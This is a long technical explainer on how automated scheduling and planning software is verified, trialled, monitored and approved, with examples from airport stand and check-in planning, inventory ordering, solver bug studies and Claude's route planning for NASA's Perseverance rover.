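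An optimal schedule can start with a large gap. For the three aircraft, the relaxed version of the problem gave a bound of zero, so the optimal schedule, which costs 10, starts with a gap of 100%. The solver closes the gap by splitting the problem into cases. If F1 parks on A, the lowest possible cost is 10, and if it parks on B or R, the lowest is 30. F1 must park on one of these three, so no schedule costs less than 10, and the gap falls to zero without any change to the schedule.

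The bound holds only for the model it comes from. Sending F2 to R at a cost of 30 was provably optimal in the model that left out buses, but it could not be done at the airport.

Comparisons in research papers can also make a scheduler look better than it is. Liu and colleagues describe a test of a learned scheduler that used the commercial solver CPLEX as its reference, with a limit of 30 minutes. When CPLEX had not proved its schedule optimal by then, the researchers still used that schedule as the reference. If it was 10% above the optimum, a learned scheduler that matched it would appear optimal despite also being 10% above the optimum.

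When demand is uncertain, a solver can close the gap completely and still produce a poor plan. Suppose the sandwich shop's planner uses five past days, with demand of 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110. A solver can prove that the best order for those days is 105, at an average cost of 18 a day. But if demand really has a standard deviation of 20, as in the original example, ordering 105 costs about 56 a day, compared with 51 for an order of 113. The gap measures only how close the plan is to the best one for the five days. In Liu and colleagues' review, a study of power-station scheduling handles this well by reporting the gap for its chosen scenarios separately from a simulated estimate of operating costs.

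### Proofs that a second program can check

An independent program can check a solver's schedule by replaying it, but this doesn't work when the result is that no schedule exists or that none is better. Some solvers therefore keep a proof log, a list of simple reasoning steps that a separate program can check without repeating the search.

For the three aircraft, the log has to rule out every schedule that costs 9 or less:

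1. No aircraft uses R, because that costs 30.
2. F2 is wide-bodied and cannot use B, so it uses A and starts by 09:14.
3. F1 cannot use A. If it went first, A would not be ready for F2 until 09:15, and if it went second, it would wait more than two hours. So F1 uses B.
4. F3 cannot use A. If it went first, A would not be ready until 09:45, and if it went second, it would wait two hours. So F3 uses B.
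5. F1 and F3 need B at overlapping times, and one of them would have to wait at least 45 minutes, which costs more than 9.

That is a contradiction, so the schedule that costs 10 is optimal. Every step follows from a rule or an earlier step, and the checker does not need to know how the solver found the steps. Vanroose, Bleukx and colleagues report in *Mutational Fuzz Testing for Constraint Modeling Systems* (2024) that solvers for true-or-false logic problems must log their steps in this way to enter their field's annual competition, and that developers have begun to use the method in constraint programming.

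A proof log starts from the low-level constraints that the solver receives. Operators usually write their rules in a more convenient language, which another program translates into these constraints. If the translation omits the 15-minute gap between aircraft, the solver will put F2 on A at 09:05 and log a valid proof that a cost of zero is optimal. An independent checker that works from the original rules would reject that schedule, so the two methods complement each other.

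### Changing the input and predicting the result

A tester would often need a better planner to know whether a planner's answer is the best one. *Metamorphic Testing of an Autonomous Delivery Robots Scheduler* (2024) addresses this problem for software that Panasonic developed to assign delivery robots to orders in Fujisawa, Japan. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a way that has a predictable effect on the output. For example, adding a stand cannot raise the lowest possible total penalty, because the old schedule is still available. Doubling every penalty must double the lowest total.

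This kind of test reveals a flaw in the simple fallback for the three aircraft, which gives each arrival the first suitable free stand in the order A, B, R. Suppose the airline cancels F1, and cleaners close A until 09:00. F3 arrives at 08:30 and takes B, F2 takes A at 09:05, and the cost is zero. If A is open all morning instead, F3 takes A, F2 has to go to R, and the cost is 30. Opening a stand earlier has made the result worse, which shows that the rule is flawed without the tester having to calculate an optimal schedule.

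*Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* tests learned policies by comparing how a policy performs in two situations. This is easier than deciding whether the policy is suboptimal in a single situation, which is as hard as optimal planning. If the policy does worse in the situation that is easier to solve, it has a fault there.

Passing such tests is much weaker evidence than failing them. A planner that held every aircraft ten minutes too long could pass them all, because it would add the same delay before and after a stand opened.

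Testers can also use fuzzing, which means generating altered inputs in very large numbers. Vanroose and colleagues took small problems from the test suite of CPMpy, a system that translates rules for several solvers. They added constraints that should change nothing, such as an existing inequality with both sides multiplied by five. If a known solution stopped working, there was a fault somewhere between the original rules and the solver's answer.

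Over about a year and a half, they found 52 different bugs. Most were crashes, which at least alert the user, but 13 produced wrong answers. Five of these came from the underlying solvers, including two in OR-Tools, the Google package that contains CP-SAT. The other eight were outside the solvers, so a solver's proof log would probably not have exposed them.

In an experiment with 1,240 problems, combining ten changes revealed 13 different bugs, compared with three when making one change at a time, even though the tester got through far fewer problems with the combined changes. Only seven of the problems required an optimal solution, so the experiment is a weak test of whether solvers wrongly claim that a schedule is optimal.

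Similar studies have found errors in other widely used programs. *Once4All* (2025) reports 45 bugs in three solvers for logic problems that include arithmetic, 43 of which the developers confirmed. Most caused crashes, but some produced wrong answers, and three had been in Z3 for more than six years. *Metamorphic Fuzzing for Multi-Agent Path Finding Algorithms* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four programs that plan routes for groups of robots, such as those in warehouses. With 100 robots on a large grid, each program produced routes over 25% worse than optimal in more than 400 cases. One program failed to solve 37 scenarios even with 30 seconds of parallel computing.

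The researchers kept changing the inputs until they found bad cases, so these numbers can't be used as failure rates, for example to calculate how often an airport would get a wrong stand plan. The cases do show that popular, well-tested software can return a wrong answer without an error message, which is a good reason to replay every schedule in a separate program.

### Exploring every order of events

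Some failures depend on the order in which events happen. Suppose two aircraft need towing, and the airport has one free tug and one free crew. One program reserves the tug and then the crew for the first tow, while another reserves the crew and then the tug for the second. If one program makes both reservations before the other starts, the tows happen one after the other. But if each makes its first reservation before either makes its second, both wait forever. Tests in which one tow always starts a few seconds earlier will never reveal the problem.

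Model checking explores every state that a simplified model of the software can reach, rather than a sample of them. In this example, it starts with nothing reserved, tries each reservation that could come next, and reaches a state in which neither program can continue. It then reports the sequence of events that led there. The developers can fix the fault by making both programs reserve the tug first.

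In *Formal Analysis of a Space-Craft Controller Using SPIN*, Havelund, Lowry and Penix (2001) applied this method to part of Remote Agent's executive before it flew on Deep Space 1. They found five errors in how simultaneous tasks interacted. The deadlock that later stopped the experiment in flight came from an error identical to one of the five, in a different part of the software. This is strong evidence that the method can find faults that ordinary testing misses, but also that a result for one part of a program does not cover the rest.

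In model checking, the number of states multiplies with each added aircraft, just as the number of possible schedules does, so developers have to simplify the model or include fewer aircraft. Model checking cannot find a fault in a part they leave out.

### Simulating the day

A replay usually tests a schedule against a single version of the day, in which everything happens on time, while simulation tests it against many versions. In the original three-aircraft plan, F2 waits ten minutes for stand A. Suppose F1 leaves on time on 60% of days, 10 minutes late on 25% and 30 minutes late on 15%. If F2 always waits for A, the penalty is 10, 20 or 40, with an average of 17. That is worse than the planner's figure of 10 but still better than the penalty of 30 for sending F2 to R.

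With hundreds of flights, a simulator draws random delays thousands of times and averages the results. Those results depend on the assumptions about delays. For example, fog can make every flight late on the same morning, and a simulator that draws each delay independently will underestimate how bad such mornings are. Like the plan checker, a simulator that doesn't model buses will not show that R is unusable. It also cannot test a situation that its developers left out, such as the flight swap that froze Hong Kong's stand-planning system.

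### Two drives on Mars

In December 2025, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used a simulation to check two drives that Anthropic's Claude, an AI model, had planned for the Perseverance rover. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Claude analysed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and set out a route as a series of waypoints, where the rover takes up new instructions. Human planners normally plan these routes in advance because signals take too long to reach Mars for them to steer the rover directly.

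Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the Perseverance rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. JPL says they did this to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. The rover then drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

*Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, adds that the simulation projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards along the route. JPL's engineers also reviewed the route and made minor changes. Ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, showed them the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, so they divided that part of the route more precisely. JPL describes the route as created "without the input of human route planners", but if Anthropic's account is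 right, that is true only of Claude's draft.

The ripples resemble the missing bus in that the reviewers had information the planner lacked. The half a million variables describe a simulated rover on simulated ground, so if the terrain data lacks a patch of soft sand, adding more variables will not reveal it. This matters on Mars, where an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

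Two successful drives are weak evidence that the waypoints were good. Perseverance can steer around obstacles between waypoints, so it might have arrived safely even if the planned route had passed too close to a rock. Neither account reports whether the simulation rejected any earlier routes, or how often the reviewers would have caught a bad one. Anthropic reports the engineers' estimate that using Claude will halve route-planning time, but doesn't say whether the estimate includes time spent on checks.

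### Checking the model itself

Generating the model from records that engineers already maintain can prevent some errors. In *Bridging Engineering and AI Planning through Model-Based Knowledge Transformation*, Nabizada, Beers and colleagues (2025) describe writing PDDL by hand as slow and error-prone. They add planning information to existing engineering models and generate the PDDL files automatically. They demonstrate the method on a case from aircraft assembly. Built-in rules check for inconsistencies, such as two types of object with the same name. When engineers change the system, they can regenerate the planner's model to match.

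This reduces copying errors but cannot supply a rule that nobody wrote down. In one example from Nabizada and colleagues, the action for assembling a part requires an available tool and marks the part as assembled. The action is consistent but deliberately simple, and it does not mark the tool as busy. A planner that allowed simultaneous actions could therefore use the same tool on two parts at once.

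*Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings* gives similar examples from emergency response, where the planner's description may have the wrong number of responders or leave out constraints that people take for granted. At an airport, staff who have always phoned for a bus before using a remote stand may not think of this as a rule, so asking the bus dispatcher what makes a stand unusable could reveal more than another week of testing the solver.

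Staff can test the model more systematically by running the checker on what the airport actually did in the past. If it rejects a schedule that worked, a rule in the model is too strict or some of the data is wrong. If it accepts one that failed because passengers had no bus, a rule is missing. Suppose buses ran out on three of the past 200 days. A random sample of 30 days would have only a 39% chance of including any of them, so it makes sense to start with days when staff recorded problems.

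Testing a planner against old schedules cannot uncover a rule that never affected them, such as a limit on a stand that opened last week. To find such rules, the airport has to compare the planner's proposals with live operations, preferably through shadow running before anyone acts on the proposals.

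## Trials, monitoring and approval in live operations

Historical replay, which runs a planner on the records of past days, is usually the first trial because it is inexpensive and cannot disrupt operations. The replay must give the planner only what staff knew at each moment. Suppose that at 08:40 a flight's estimated arrival changed from 09:00 to 09:25. A replay that uses 09:25 from the start gives the planner information nobody had before 08:40. Testers can avoid this by feeding in each message at the time it originally arrived.

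Even a careful replay cannot show how people would have reacted to a different schedule. Suppose an airline's passengers queued for 12 minutes at desks 10 to 15, and the new planner would have put the airline at desks 60 to 65. The records don't show what queue would have formed there. Some passengers might have gone to the usual desks first, and the airline might have phoned to ask for its old desks back. A simulator can include such reactions only by making assumptions about how passengers and the airline would behave.

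A replay is therefore most reliable for decisions on which the old and new planners agree, but those decisions matter least to the comparison. If the new planner changes 60 of 600 decisions, the result depends on assumptions about at least those 60, so testers should report how many decisions changed alongside the result.

### From live data to live decisions

Shadow running adds live data, which can reveal messages that arrive late or twice, fields that another system leaves blank, and searches that miss their deadline on a busy server. But nobody acts on the output, so the trial can't show how the planner performs once its own decisions affect operations.

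This can make a good planner look bad. The shop in the soup example sells about 700 tins a week. Suppose a new planner's order-up-to level is 200 tins lower than the old one's. During shadow running, the old planner's orders keep refilling the shelves, so the new planner proposes about 500 tins every week. After ten weeks, its proposals appear to fall 2,000 tins short. In live use, it would order 500 once and about 700 a week from then on. Testers could give the new planner its own simulated stock, but they would have to guess what customers would have bought from it.

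Staff can also use both planners in parallel and compare their plans before releasing one. An experienced controller may notice immediately that the new plan uses a remote stand when no bus is free. But this adds work, so busy staff may only glance at the new plan, or prefer whichever plan looks familiar. Removing the labels from the plans before asking staff which they would release reduces this preference for the familiar one.

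Limited release puts the new planner in charge of one terminal or one group of products. It is the first stage to show how crews, customers and suppliers react, but the rest of the operation can hide the planner's mistakes. If the planner controls one of four terminals and keeps running out of stands, aircraft can use the other three, but that spare capacity is gone once it controls all four.

Using the new planner for all operations tests it at full scale but leaves nothing to compare it with. To allow a comparison, an operator can use the old planner on a few randomly chosen days or for a small share of products. If the new planner is better, those days or products will have worse plans, but the old planner stays in working order as a fallback. Such comparisons seem to be rare. Liu and colleagues found no common basis for judging how scheduling systems perform over the long run in the field.

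### A year of pre-production in Paris

Groupe ADP, which runs the Paris airports, tested a new check-in desk planner alongside its old commercial tool, whose technology was about 20 years old. *Check-In Desk Scheduling Optimisation at CDG International Airport* (Falque, Audemard and colleagues, 2024) reports that the new planner had been in pre-production for a year.

Each flight, or group of flights from one airline, needs a fixed number of adjacent desks in the same zone. The planner uses constraint programming to maximise a total score based on the airlines' preferences. It can also assign a flight to a dummy desk that scores zero, which leaves the flight without a real desk until someone finds one.

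For a week at Orly airport in May 2023, with 326 desks and 2,224 tasks, the planner's best settings left about 244 check-ins, or at least 11%, without desks. The same settings left 274 without desks when the planner treated the week as a single problem instead of splitting it by terminal and day, so at least 30 of those were due to the search and not to a shortage of desks. Falque and colleagues do not report how many check-ins the old tool left without desks that week, which would have been one of the most useful comparisons.

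Staff compared the two planners' schedules by eye because the planners' objectives use different scales. A numerical comparison was still possible, since one program could have scored both schedules by counting check-ins without desks, airline preferences met and corrections staff made before release.

The tests also show that the solver's own running time can be much shorter than the total time needed to produce a schedule. With the best settings and without splitting, the solver took 12 to 14 seconds, but the whole process took 107 or 108 seconds, mostly because the software had to translate the model first. The solver stops when it has found no improvement for five seconds, so the same input can produce different schedules, and a busier server might produce worse ones. Falque and colleagues sensibly ran each case five times on the airport's own system.

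Falque and colleagues conclude that the group "starts replacing" its old tool with the new one. The new interface lets staff correct schedules by hand, so the schedules do not necessarily go out automatically. No later account seems to report whether the group completed the change, how often staff corrected the schedules, or whether passengers queued for less time. Falque and colleagues describe lower licence fees, control over the airport's data and a modern web interface. These benefits may well justify the change, but they do not show that the schedules are better. The lead author's company, Exakis Nelite, also funded his thesis, *Optimization of passenger flows and resource management* (2023), so an independent evaluation would be valuable.

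### Trials when shops or gates affect one another

An airport cannot always test a planner by using it on half the check-in desks and comparing them with the other half. Check-in decisions affect how passengers move through the airport (Lalita and Murthy, *The Airport Check-in Counter Allocation Problem*, 2022), so a new plan for one half could change the queues at the other.

A trial can also overstate a planner's benefit when shops share a warehouse. Suppose two shops could each sell 60 units, but the warehouse has only 100. When both use the same planner, each gets 50. In a trial, one shop switches to a planner that sends its order an hour earlier. That shop gets 60 and the other gets 40, so the new planner appears to increase sales by 50%. But total sales are still 100, and if both shops switched, each would get 50 again.

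The retailer can avoid this by randomly assigning whole regions, each with its own warehouse, to one planner or the other. This makes the trial less precise, because shops in the same region tend to have good and bad weeks together. If there are $n$ shops in regions of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between shops in the same region, the trial has about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

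independent shops. With 400 shops in eight regions and a correlation of 0.1, that is only 68. The number of regions matters too. There are 70 ways to choose four regions out of eight, so even the most favourable result has a 1 in 70 probability of being luck. With four regions, the probability is 1 in 6, which is too high to be convincing.

An airport can alternate between planners instead. It should switch when little carries over from one day to the next, perhaps at 3 a.m., although aircraft parked overnight will still be on the stands the previous planner assigned. To keep the days comparable, staff could toss a coin to decide which of two consecutive Mondays gets the new planner. If they just alternated weeks, the switches could coincide with another fortnightly pattern, such as payday travel.

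If $\sigma$ is the day-to-day standard deviation of the measure and $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting, a common rule of thumb gives

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

days with each planner, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If average taxi time varies by 1.5 minutes from day to day, American Airlines could confirm a saving of two minutes, like the one it reports at Dallas, with about nine days on each planner. A saving of half a minute would take 144.

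For stock, comparing regions would work better than alternating between planners. In the soup example, each order has to last 12 days, so after a switch the shop is still selling what the previous planner ordered. If researchers used four-week periods and discarded the first 12 days of each, a 26-week trial would contain only six full periods.

Researchers should choose the measures before the trial starts and include those that could get worse as the planner improves the main one. For a stand planner, the main measure might be total delay, with limits on passengers' walking distance and the number of tows.

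Researchers should also count the days on which the new planner fails. Suppose delays average 10 minutes on 80 ordinary days and 40 minutes on 10 stormy days with either planner, which gives an overall average of 13.3 minutes. If the new planner crashes in every storm and the researchers leave those days out, its average is 10 minutes, and it wrongly appears to cut delays by 25%.

### What to monitor after release

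A trial covers only the conditions that occurred while it ran, so staff need to keep measuring afterwards.

| Measure | What to record | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Input errors | Missing, late or impossible values | A data feed repeats the same arrival time for an hour |
| Infeasible schedules | Rules broken according to an independent checker, and cases with no schedule | Failures cluster at one terminal |
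| Solve time | Time from new data to a usable schedule | The slowest runs approach the deadline |
| Overrides | Each change, the reason and the result | Staff keep making the same correction |
| Service | Delays, stockouts or missed observations | Service worsens while the planner's score improves |
| Severe losses | Large losses and near misses | Spare stands run out more often |

Average run times can hide runs that miss a deadline. With one setting in the Paris tests, processing one of Orly's terminals took between 182 and 854 seconds, adding together the times for its parts. The slowest run would have been too late for an airport that allowed ten minutes.

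Gradual changes are also easy to miss. Suppose controllers normally override 30 of 600 stand allocations a day, with a standard deviation of about five, and an alarm goes off above 46. If the average rises to 36, that alarm would take about four weeks to go off. A running total detects the change sooner. If $x_t$ is the number of overrides on day $t$, then

$$C_t = \max(0,\ C_{t-1} + x_t - 33)$$

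stays near zero at the normal rate but grows by about three a day at the new one. With an alarm at 26, staff would usually know in about nine days. Storms cause many overrides at once, so staff would need to set the alarm from past data instead of assuming that each override is independent.

Rare losses are harder to monitor because waiting for them is expensive. Suppose a new planner saves $3,000 a day but makes a $2 million failure happen once every 250 days instead of once every 500. The extra failures cost an average of $4,000 a day, so the planner loses an average of $1,000 a day. Yet a 90-day trial has a 70% chance of including no such failure. Near misses provide earlier evidence. An airport could track how often it has no spare stand left, and a retailer could track how often one unusually large order would have filled a warehouse.

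### When to test the planner again

Staff should test the planner again before using it after changes such as a new rule, different objective weights, a solver upgrade or a change to a data feed. Even small changes can matter. If a feed switches from local time to Greenwich time, for example, every summer arrival in London moves by an hour. Staff can rerun a fixed set of past days, including every day that previously caused a failure, and examine the schedules that have changed.

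A retrained policy needs the same treatment even if its code is unchanged. A two-month manual review would not keep up with a six-week retraining cycle like the one planned for DeepStock, so most tests have to run automatically, with people examining the exceptions.

Changes outside the software can also be a reason to retest. If an airport tested its planner with up to 600 flights a day and the summer timetable has 680, the earlier results may no longer apply. A serious incident or a lasting rise in overrides is another reason. During retesting, staff could return to the previous version if it still works with the current data.

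### Rehearsing the fallback at full load

A fallback can pass a rehearsal on a quiet Sunday and still fail on a busy Friday. Suppose three controllers each need four minutes to change a stand by hand, so they can make 45 changes an hour between them. They can easily handle Sunday's 20 requests an hour. On Friday, 60 requests an hour arrive for two hours, which leaves a backlog of 30, and the next request waits 40 minutes. If ground crews need an answer within 15 minutes, the fallback has failed, even if the controllers clear the backlog later.

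A useful rehearsal therefore reproduces the timing of events as well as their number. The organiser can take a busy past day, send its messages to the controllers at their original pace, and switch off the planner without warning partway through. An independent checker then counts the broken rules, while observers record which crews got their instructions too late. The rehearsal has to include every grade of staff who would work during a real failure, whereas Hong Kong's cargo terminal had trained only its supervisors.

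If staff cannot manage the full load, they need a rule for reducing it. They could stop making changes that only shorten passengers' walks, or ask the airline to cancel some flights. The rehearsal should also test that rule, including whether anyone on duty has the authority to use it.

Switching back to the planner also needs practice. During the outage, staff may have moved 80 aircraft that the planner still lists at their old stands. Staff have to enter those moves while new flights keep arriving, and check the records before the planner releases anything. After they have rehearsed on past data, the airport could run a busy live hour by hand, with the planner ready to take over.

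### Who has to approve a planner

Operators run most of these tests by choice. Whether anyone else must approve the planner depends mainly on whether it affects safety and who owns it.

| Text | Is it binding? | What it means for scheduling software |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | No | Proposes standards for machine learning in aviation |
| FAA's Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance (2024) | No | Sets out principles for approving AI in aviation |
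| EU AI Act (2024) | Yes | Places few duties on most civil planners and exempts purely military ones |
| NASA's software engineering requirements, NPR 7150.2D | Yes, for NASA and for suppliers whose contracts include them | Cover planners on the ground and on board |
| US Defense Department's Instruction 5000.98 and Manual 5000.101 (2024) | Yes, within the department | Cover operational testing, including tests of AI-enabled systems |

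The standards that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed in November 2025 cover machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, so they could be relevant to a departure sequencer with a learned taxi-time forecast but not to a conventional solver. Older rules are stricter in practice. EU Regulation 2017/373 requires air traffic service providers to assess the safety of changes to their systems, whether or not the software contains AI, and Regulation 139/2014 puts a similar duty on airport operators. Neither requires proof that a planner saves time. A check-in desk planner like the one in Paris has little effect on flight safety, so it probably needs no approval from an aviation regulator.

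The FAA's roadmap distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that continue to learn in use, which are harder to approve because tests of an earlier version may not apply to the current one. The roadmap creates no approval process for scheduling software. When the FAA changes its own air traffic systems, it follows its internal safety-management process, which would cover a departure scheduler such as TFDM. Part 5 of the US aviation regulations also requires airlines to assess safety risks when they introduce new systems, but such an assessment is not FAA certification of a gate planner such as Smart Gating.

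The EU AI Act covers software that infers how to produce its outputs, which includes learned policies. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on that definition exclude some conventional optimisation, so many solvers may fall outside the Act. The Act leaves most detailed requirements for aviation products to aviation law. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in road traffic and electricity supply, but not stand allocation or stock ordering.

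A crew scheduling system that gives the best shifts to staff it predicts will be punctual could count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, because the Act's high-risk list includes systems that allocate work according to people's behaviour or personal traits. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same transport planner to an army and a commercial port, only the army's use is exempt.

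NASA's requirements vary with the software's class, which depends largely on what a failure could damage. They are much lighter for a research prototype on the ground. One requirement especially relevant to planners is acceptance testing of data, rules and code that staff load or send to a spacecraft, if these affect how its software behaves. A new rule for an onboard planner could therefore need testing even if the program has not changed.

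The US defence documents apply most strictly to programmes on the operational test director's oversight list, whose test plans the director must approve. A large command system may be on that list, but a small tool such as the bomb-storage planner A-MSP may not be, which would leave the service freer to decide how to test it. The better-known Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons, so it does not cover software that assigns cargo to ships.

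Automated inventory planners generally need no approval from a sector regulator in the EU or the United States. Under EU guidelines, medicine wholesalers should validate their computer systems before use, because a wrong stock record could lead them to ship the wrong drug. But an ordinary retailer can train a new ordering policy and let it order a million products the same day, without asking anyone outside the company.
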